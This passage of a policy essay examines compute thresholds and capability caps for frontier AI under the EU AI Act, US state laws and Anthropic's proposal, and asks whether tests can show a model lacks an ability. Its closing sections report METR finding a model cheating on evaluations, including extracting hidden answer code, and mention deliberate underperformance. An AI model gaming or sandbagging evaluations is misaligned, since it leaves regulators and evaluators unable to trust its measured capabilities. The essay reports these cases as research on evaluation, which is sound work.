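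*Article 51*, on the European Commission's website, puts a model in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Article 52 requires a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate their total training compute before the main pretraining run begins, so the Commission can learn about a model before it exists.

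The provider can contest the presumption in the same notification. It can argue, for example, that the model will be less capable than the most advanced models, supporting this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is unfinished. The Commission strongly advises the provider to describe the model's design, data and training methods too. The evidence has to call the presumption "manifestly" into question, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

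A provider can also argue that its model has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk. It cannot base this argument on its safeguards, because the Commission reasons that a risk controlled by safeguards still exists and must be managed. A provider that contests the presumption must keep fulfilling its duties until it learns that the Commission has accepted its case. It must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

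The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, data and training compute, its benchmark results and autonomy, and how many businesses and people use it. Starting six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

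### What counts toward 10²⁵ FLOP

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. They exclude compute used for safety tests and for exploratory experiments that only teach the developer's staff how to train models better.

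If a developer trains on text that another model generated, it must count the operations used to generate that text, unless the text is publicly available. The count includes text the developer discarded, so in the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count all 100. But a developer that distils a stronger model into a smaller one does not have to count the compute used to train the stronger model.

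The Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30%. A provider could therefore honestly report 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that actually used 1.17 × 10²⁵. That does little harm when 10²⁵ FLOP is a trigger. If it were a cap and inspectors had to be sure that nobody exceeded it, they could accept only reports below about 7.7 × 10²⁴.

The Commission also treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the duties of a provider of such a model.

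According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will stay below that line. This is deliberate, because the Commission wants to spare the many businesses that adapt existing models. But a third is a lot of compute for post-training. DeepSeek-R1's post-training used only about a quarter as much compute as the training before it. An outside company could post-train a base model on the same relative scale and not count as a provider, although the result might be far more capable than the original. The Commission expects modifications to use more compute in future and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

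### Two models under the rules

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 150 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual formula. The data are poor, and the finished model does no better than two-year-old systems.

The company notifies the Commission before training. At that point it probably doesn't know that the model will be weak, so it has little evidence to contest the presumption with. Even if it forecasts a weak model and contests the presumption, it has to assess risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft until the Commission agrees. A company with a weak model therefore does some months of unnecessary work before these obligations end.

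A second hypothetical company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A trillion of those tokens come from a much stronger model with 500 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating that text adds 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 5.8 × 10²⁴. The presumption does not apply to the smaller model, even though it is nearly as capable as the best on the market.

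If the company had instead generated ten times as much text and kept only the best tenth, the generated text would have added 10²⁵ FLOP, and the total of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ would have exceeded the threshold. The rule on discarded text therefore covers some developers who gain capability from computation outside the training run, provided they count it honestly.

In principle, the small model already belongs in the systemic-risk class, because the first condition in Article 51 concerns capability, not compute. But somebody has to notice that the model qualifies. The Act leaves the Commission to specify how to test for high-impact capabilities. Under the guidelines, until it does so, providers have to notify the Commission only on the basis of compute, whether that is the total for a new model or the amount used in a large enough modification of an existing systemic-risk model. The Commission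 will most likely learn about the small model from published benchmarks or its scientific panel, after the model has gone on sale. If it then designates the model as equivalent to the most advanced ones, the extra duties begin on the day the provider hears of the decision.

These laws are therefore more likely to correct the treatment of a weak model above the compute threshold than to catch a strong model below it. The weak model's developer has good reason to contest a presumption that costs it money. A public authority with many other duties has to find the strong model, and that model's developer gains by staying quiet.

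### A definition that moves with the frontier

The European Commission says in the guidelines that it expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to change as capabilities increase. Suppose that the best model scores 100 on a general index this year and that several models score 130 next year. A model that scores 100 counts as high-impact now but may not in a year, although it would be just as useful to somebody planning a cyberattack.

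A compute threshold that picks out the most advanced models is defensible as a trigger, because regulators have limited staff and new dangers are most likely to show up first in those models. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability.

A definition relative to the most advanced models cannot serve as a ceiling. If every developer improved at the same pace, the ceiling would rise with them and never stop anyone. If the law instead banned every model with high-impact capabilities, the best remaining model would become the most advanced, and the ban would then apply to it too.

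Legislators could solve this by setting a fixed date, for example by forbidding any model that clearly outperforms the best one available on 1 January 2027 and keeping copies of a few models from that time for comparison. This would be an ordinary capability cap, and inspectors would have the usual difficulty showing that a new model stays under it. They could still use the compute presumption to decide which models to examine first.

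A cap would also need a different procedure. The Act lets a provider continue training while the Commission considers its arguments, but under a cap the provider would have to wait, and before training it could offer only unreliable forecasts of capability. Designation would also come too late for a cap. When the Commission designates a model that is already on the market, a trigger delays risk assessment, but under a cap the forbidden model would already exist and thousands of people might have downloaded it.

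### Fines, and a line that has not moved

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include failing to notify. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act's better-known maximum of 7% is for prohibited practices such as social scoring.

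The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider if it refuses. This is the closest the Act comes to forbidding a general-purpose model. The Commission decides case by case whether to use this power, and no level of compute or capability triggers it automatically.

Enforcement has begun with requests for information. According to the Taiwanese news report *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準* (UDN), the European Commission confirmed on 1 September 2026 that it had sent these requests to about 30 AI companies, and described this as a preliminary step.

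The compute threshold dates from 2023, and a fixed threshold becomes worse at selecting models as training methods improve and developers spend more. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early that year listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reports that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act, but *Article 51* as amended still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

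Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, told Taiwan's Central News Agency that hundreds would do so over the next few years, and that nobody knew how the Commission would supervise them all. The Act treats successful challenges to the presumption as exceptional, but if most models above the threshold are ordinary, challenges will become routine and the Commission will spend its time reading arguments about harmless models.

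Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would cut that work, but it would also leave more strong models below the threshold, where the Commission has to find them itself. This matters less the better the Commission's capability tests are, so it is unfortunate that the note put the systemic-risk criteria further down the list.

### American versions

The US has tried several ways of combining compute and capability criteria. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined the models it covered partly by what they could do. Pistillo and colleagues quote its examples, which include making it substantially easier for non-experts to acquire biological weapons and helping a model escape human control through deception. The order told the Commerce Department to define technical conditions for reporting. In the meantime, it set compute thresholds and gave developers no way to contest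 them.

Early drafts of California's SB 1047 came closer to the European design. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and models that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. A developer was exempt from most of the duties if it could reasonably rule out that its model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. Like the AI Act, the drafts could therefore cover capable models below the compute threshold and lift most duties from less dangerous ones above it, but developers had to make both judgments about their own models.

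Unlike the European definition, the drafts' "similar performance" clause set a fixed standard, the performance of models trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. As the frontier advanced, the clause would have covered more models every year, including those from small companies that had only caught up with 2024. A rule about a fixed level of danger should work this way, but its growing coverage also makes it unpopular. A company might not have known whether the law covered its model until it had trained and tested it.

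Legislators dropped the clause and added a cost test, so the bill covered a model only if training it also cost more than $100 million. The final bill treated a covered model as new if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The European rule uses a fraction instead of a fixed amount. The bill passed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous. The dropped clause would have partly met that objection, but it would still have missed a small model that was good at one dangerous task and mediocre on general benchmarks.

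Later state laws have kept the compute line and left out the capability side. The table compares the texts.

| Text | What it covers | What follows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, early drafts | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or with similar performance | Safety duties before and after training, unless the developer rules out hazardous capabilities | Amended |
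| SB 1047, final text | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, and a duty of reasonable care to avoid critical harms | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Published safety framework and test summaries, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
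| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Fines in Europe can reach 3% of annual revenue. New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

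Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which makes developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported all three laws. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so binding rules might have missed the real dangers.

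CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed and that the ones that became law mostly wrote existing industry practice into statute. For example, the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiations with the governor removed that prohibition.

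Even the modest laws may not last. Tech Policy Press's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would suspend the California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws for three years. The bill would also require companies to report incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

### Anthropic's proposal

By June 2026, Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before going on sale. In the framework that accompanied his essay, Anthropic (2026) proposes that the law should cover developers that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

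Covered developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results and hire an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report and could publicly disagree with it. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue.

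Compute only determines who has to go through this process, and what happens next depends on risk. Under one option that Anthropic sets out, a government agency could act if the company's own assessment or the independent evaluation found that a model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could fine the company, stop it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court first and might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of the risk.

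This option would give the combination of compute and capability more force than any of the American laws do, because a finding about risk could keep a model off the market. It still would not cap capability, since a developer could build a model of any strength, use it internally, and release it once the safeguards were good enough. It also relies heavily on the evaluator. Anthropic admits that companies might look for a lenient one, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

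Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and says that over time "it may make sense" to introduce a threshold based on capabilities. It does not define that threshold or say when to introduce it, though it would have the agency review the criteria every year. Until the criteria changed, the second imagined company, with its strong model of 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have no duties under the framework, and no authority could designate the model. If a company that was already covered built and sold the same model, it would at least have to include the model in its risk reports, which cover everything it offers to customers.

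### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) offer a rival view in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They argue that the law should target large AI developers rather than dangerous models. It would cover any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or on computing power. They estimate that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, so regulators would have a short list that changed slowly.

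Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose model thresholds partly because of how companies now build AI systems. A product may combine several models with other software, and its abilities depend on the models, the software and the inference compute used to run them. A threshold for one model's training compute misses most of this. It also becomes outdated quickly. Critics of SB 1047 complained that as computing got cheaper, the bill would cover models far behind the frontier, so legislators added the cost test. An agency could have the power to revise the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt this would be easy.

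They also point to dangers that aren't tied to any particular model. An employee might steal the secret of a better training method, or sabotage the systems that keep internal models under control. A law that regulates a company's conduct can deal with both. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers this way, because those companies change their products faster than anyone can write rules for each product.

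Ball and Ramakrishnan are persuasive about supervision, and Erben and colleagues, who support a threshold for models, concede that the uncertainties they encountered illustrate the problems of regulating individual models. But spending is a proxy too. It measures a company's resources, and a dangerous model needs fewer resources each year. A small firm that distils a leading model, or finds a much cheaper way to train, may never reach a spending threshold set for large companies, while a large firm with mediocre models would stay under supervision. Companies can also divide spending between affiliates or partners, so a law based on spending would need careful rules on which budgets to add together.

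The two approaches can work together, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements might still concern the properties of models. SB 53 and Anthropic's framework both use compute to identify a type of model, and revenue or spending to identify the companies with the heaviest duties. Requiring both keeps the burden off small firms, but a small firm with a frontier model escapes those duties. The European designation procedure is slow, but it could still reach that firm.

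Company size is of limited use for a cap because it doesn't determine which model a company must not build. It can still help inspectors decide whose offices to visit and whose records to read, and an embedded evaluator would naturally be attached to a company.

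## Whether there is a single human level to set the limit at

OpenAI would set the level of a capability cap relative to people. But in the post that NDTV Profit reproduces, Altman does not say which people, at which tasks, or how to combine a model's strengths and weaknesses, and any of these choices can decide whether a model is legal.

### One model, several verdicts

Suppose a regulator sets the human level at 100 in each of five fields and tests an imaginary model.

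| Field | Model's score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 140 |
| Cybersecurity | 130 |
| Writing | 95 |
| Long-term memory | 60 |
| Physical tasks | 50 |

The model's average score is 95, so it complies with a cap of 100 on the average. It breaks a cap of 100 on each field, because it scores above 100 in two of them. It easily meets a cap that applies only to models better than people at almost everything, as the proposed ban on superintelligence does.

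The average also depends on how the regulator draws up the list, so the same model can be legal under one list and illegal under another. If the regulator leaves out physical tasks, the mean of the other four fields is 106, and the model is illegal. If the regulator keeps physical tasks but splits mathematics into algebra and geometry, and the model scores 140 in both, the mean is 102.5 and the model is also illegal.

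Many researchers leave out physical tasks. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, does not require physical skills for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Including physical tasks would lower most systems' averages. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. But failing at these tasks does not make a model less useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

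### Which people

Researchers compare AI with very different groups of people. In a newer DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues would compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a model's English writing with that of literate adults. One of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

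The choice of reference group matters most for rare skills. Suppose one adult in 1,000 can break into a protected computer network. A model slightly worse than the weakest of these people would still outperform the other 99.9% of adults. The median adult cannot do the task, so a cap at the median would forbid almost any ability in this field. Experts are a better reference group for dangerous skills, since an attacker's main obstacle is often the lack of expert help. But a model at expert level could still give thousands of attackers that help.

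A cap at the level of the best person in the world would permit more. If that person would score 150 in each of the example's five fields, the imaginary model would be legal in all of them. The best human score is also hard to determine, because it depends on who took the test. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile for this reason.

No one is an expert in everything. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, and points out that an educated adult can't play chess like a grandmaster. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, mostly from DeepMind, accept in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that a model that only matched human experts, but did so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably be a form of superintelligence. Even a model at the human median in everything would be unusually well-rounded. If ten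 abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is higher, but it must be well below half.

Another drawback of percentiles for OpenAI's purposes is that a model that outperforms everybody is at the top of the scale, whether it is slightly better than the best person or a thousand times better. A limit on how far AI may exceed people needs a scale that continues upwards. Genewein and colleagues extend the scale by comparing AI with groups of people. They reserve "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. The definition is clear, but nobody could run that comparison as a test.

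Genewein and colleagues limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable, which raises the human level. If the people in the comparison were allowed to use AI assistants, OpenAI's cap would rise with every new model, much like a ceiling based on the AI Act's moving definition. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving human participants the same tools as the AI system, which is fair for a scientific comparison. A regulator, however, would have to exclude AI models from those tools or allow only tools that existed by a fixed date.

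### Attempts at a single scale

Morris and colleagues sort AI systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general. A "Competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one at or above the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one at or above the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) says that a general system has to reach a level's percentile across most tasks.

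If 100 in the example is the median of skilled adults, the imaginary model beats it in only two of five fields, so it falls short of "Competent AGI". A ban starting at that level would permit the model even if it were a virtuoso at breaking into computers. Morris and colleagues recognise that a general system may perform some tasks at a higher level than its label suggests. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that "narrow" and "general" are too few categories and propose five degrees of generality. Their scale describes breadth better, but a regulator would still need to know which tasks a model was good at.

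DeepMind's newer framework has no overall level. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and report what percentage of the human sample a system outperforms in each. They still have to combine test scores within each faculty. Legal, medical, historical and scientific knowledge all count as memory, for instance, so a regulator worried about virology would have to look at the individual tests.

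*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does produce a total score, out of 100. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten areas, worth up to 10 points each, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
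|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Newer models would probably do better, but the method would still give full marks to any model that can do what a well-educated adult can do, and no credit for anything beyond that. GPT-5 already had 10 out of 10 in mathematics, so a later model that solved famous open problems would also get 10. If the regulator in the example counted every score above 100 as 100, the imaginary model's average would fall from 95 to 81. Enforcing a cap requires measuring how far a model has gone beyond people, and a total of this kind only measures what it still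 lacks.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could be misleading. A model with 90 points and no long-term memory storage would in effect have amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also say that other weightings could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly objects that the psychological theory fixes the list of areas but leaves researchers to choose how to weight and combine them.

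The Epoch Capabilities Index has no maximum score. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method, which places many benchmarks on one scale. It draws on item-response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In a standard version of that theory,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 0.1. A model with an ability of 160 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 150 and 27% on one of difficulty 170. In practice, researchers know only the scores, and a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that fit them best. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests together.

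*Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The index's benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work as an agent. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, 167 points, so its lead over GPT-5 is almost as large as GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The index cannot show how any of the three compares with a person, because its fixed points are models. Log-perplexity, the other single scale available, has no marked human level either.

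The index also doesn't show differences between fields. A model that scores 73% on a coding test and 27% on an equally difficult writing test would get about the same value as a model with the opposite results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes a trade-off in which Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie the index to anything outside them, but the result is harder to interpret. METR's time horizon uses a human unit, the time people need for tasks that a model can complete, but researchers have questioned how well it applies outside software.

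### One general factor, uneven abilities

A single index would be reasonable if all abilities rose together, and there is good evidence that many do. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared 19 language models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. He used principal component analysis to find the one combined score that best accounts for the differences between models. That score accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for human intelligence tests. Krakauer also cites an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found 66%.

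Part of this agreement comes from progress over time, because later models were better than early ones at everything. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the share fell to 77%. The share may also be falling as developers specialise. On four of the benchmarks, one score explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The later group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence.

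Evidence of uneven ability is easy to find too. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in one batch, a 500,000-line program translated into another programming language in under two weeks, and nearly a thousand security flaws found in the Linux kernel. Yet *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, repeatedly failing at a task about chess endgames. It persisted with a bad strategy even though it had already loaded software that could have checked whether its positions were valid. One anecdote from early 2026 proves little about later models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws on broader evidence and also finds capabilities "jagged" and hard to assess with a single metric.

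These findings are compatible. Suppose three models score 100, 120 and 140 in mathematics and 20, 30 and 40 in long-term memory. A single factor explains all the variation between the models because the two scores rise together. Even so, the strongest model is far above the human level in mathematics and far below it in long-term memory. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) found roughly this pattern. The systems it tested had similar strengths and weaknesses at different overall levels, with language and factual memory among the strongest abilities and planning among the weakest.

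Krakauer's result therefore supports using an index to rank models, but it does not show that a model crosses the human level in every field at about the same time. None of his five benchmarks tests cyberattack, biological weapons or physical skills, so they cannot show whether these abilities improve along with the others.

### What to cap

A regulator could cap the score in each dangerous field, the highest score in any field, or a general index. The table shows how each rule applies to the imaginary model, using the simple average as the index.

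| Rule | Verdict | Useful ability lost | Danger let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100 in cybersecurity | Forbidden | Expert help with finding and repairing security flaws | Dangerous fields that nobody listed |
| At most 100 in every field | Forbidden | Superhuman mathematics and other harmless skills | Fields that nobody tested |
| Average of at most 100 | Permitted | Balanced models just above 100 | Extreme ability in a few fields |

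Limiting the average score protects least against misuse. The developer could raise the model's cybersecurity score from 130 to 155 and the average would only reach 100, which is still legal. A model that scored 101 in all five fields would be illegal, although it would be much less useful to an attacker. Weakness in one field does not offset strength in another when a person can supply what the model lacks. For example, a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank can rely on his own hands and memory.

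Capping the highest score closes that gap but would ban many existing systems. Morris and colleagues class AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish as superhuman narrow systems, so the rule would ban both. It would also ban many general models already in use, since Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects. A regulator could allow these systems by raising the limit to 150, but that would also permit a score of 150 in cybersecurity.

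Caps on dangerous fields would in principle leave the imaginary model's mathematics unrestricted, but how much they limit other abilities in practice depends on how closely those abilities are connected. Krakauer found that mathematics and science scores stayed closely linked in the 2023–24 models even after he removed the general factor, though the link had weakened by mid-2024. If skill at cyberattack is tied to programming in the same way, developers may have to limit both, and defenders would lose the kind of AI help that found flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted the repairs.

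A field can also contain several abilities. A score of 130 in cybersecurity might be the average of 180 for finding flaws and 80 for avoiding detection, so the regulator would have to cap specific tasks. Two of the clearest candidates are creating pandemic pathogens and running cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI systems that can do these things and note that they could arrive before AGI.

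The argument is different for a system that escapes human control. It would have to plan, remember and recover from mistakes without a person filling the gaps, so its weaknesses offer some protection, which is the best reason to watch a general index as well. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its worst part, but they also describe how developers get around weak parts, for example by giving a model very long texts to work from in place of a lasting memory. A low score may therefore be due as much to the harness as to the model.

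On present evidence, caps on specific dangerous abilities are the most defensible choice against misuse, with a general index used to trigger closer inspection. That could change if researchers repeated Krakauer's analysis with many more models from 2026 and added tests of dangerous skills. They would need to report how far a model's score in a dangerous field differs from its general score. If the difference were rarely more than 5 points, rather than the 35 in the imaginary model, a cap of 100 on the average would hold cybersecurity to about 105, and separate caps would add little.

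Researchers could also test whether novices can complete a harmless version of a dangerous task with help from a model that is strong in that field and weak elsewhere. If the novices mostly failed, uneven models would be less dangerous than they look, and a cap on general ability would be easier to defend. Developers could try to train models that are weak at cyberattack but still good at programming. If that proved impossible, a cap on cyberattack would remove almost as much useful ability as a general cap.

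## Whether a test can show that a model lacks an ability

To approve a model under a cap on cyberattack or any other ability, inspectors have to show that the model stays below the limit. This is hard even when the model does its best and the developer hides nothing, and deliberate underperformance or concealment would make it harder.

Suppose inspectors have a model attack a test computer 100 times, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds 2.95%. The inspectors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. But a model with a 3% success rate could still pass this test, and it would give an attacker who tries 100 times a 95% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

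Inspectors can run more trials, but to show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, they would have to see about 5,800 failures in a row. At those levels, they need about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker might make.

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. If the inspectors made five attempts on each of 20 computers, and the model always succeeds or always fails on a given computer, they have only 20 observations. The upper bound on the share of computers it can break into is 14%. Dependence can also make repeated attempts less dangerous than the formula implies. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in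 one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 96% within four, so its failures must have been concentrated in tasks that it rarely or never solves.

All of these trials use the model with one prompt and one harness. Even a million failures would not rule out success with a different prompt or harness.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. Players score higher when they need fewer actions compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results in two harnesses, published on the same day in September 2026. In the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and compressed the game record when that record grew long.

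| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained the likely cause. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

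The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, which is a good reason for ARC Prize to keep using it. Comparisons go wrong when people mix scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored in the Standard harness.

For a cap, only the higher score matters. An inspector enforcing a 70% limit would have wrongly approved Astra after testing it in the Standard harness. To catch the mistake, the inspector would have had to think of another way to run the model. Spending more would not have helped, because every run in the table's right-hand column cost less than every run in the middle column.

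That idea doesn't have to come from the developer. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, says it raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark from the official 30.16% to 99.95%. The company is promoting its own product, so the claim needs independent confirmation. If it is true, the official score for Opus 5 understated the model's capability by even more than Astra's did.

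### When the model cheats

Inspectors may not agree on what counts as a success. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. Cheating means exploiting a flaw in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

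METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest tasks take people about a day, so the last figure extrapolates far beyond the test. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

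When a model cheats on a task, inspectors can't tell whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure is reasonable for ranking models, but it can set the upper bound on a model's ability too low. Discarding the attempt is no safer, since METR lost its data on several of the most informative long tasks that way. Inspectors could fix the flaws that allowed the cheating and run the tasks again. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat. If the cap covers cyberattack ability, the cheating might itself be evidence of that ability.

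### Gains without retraining

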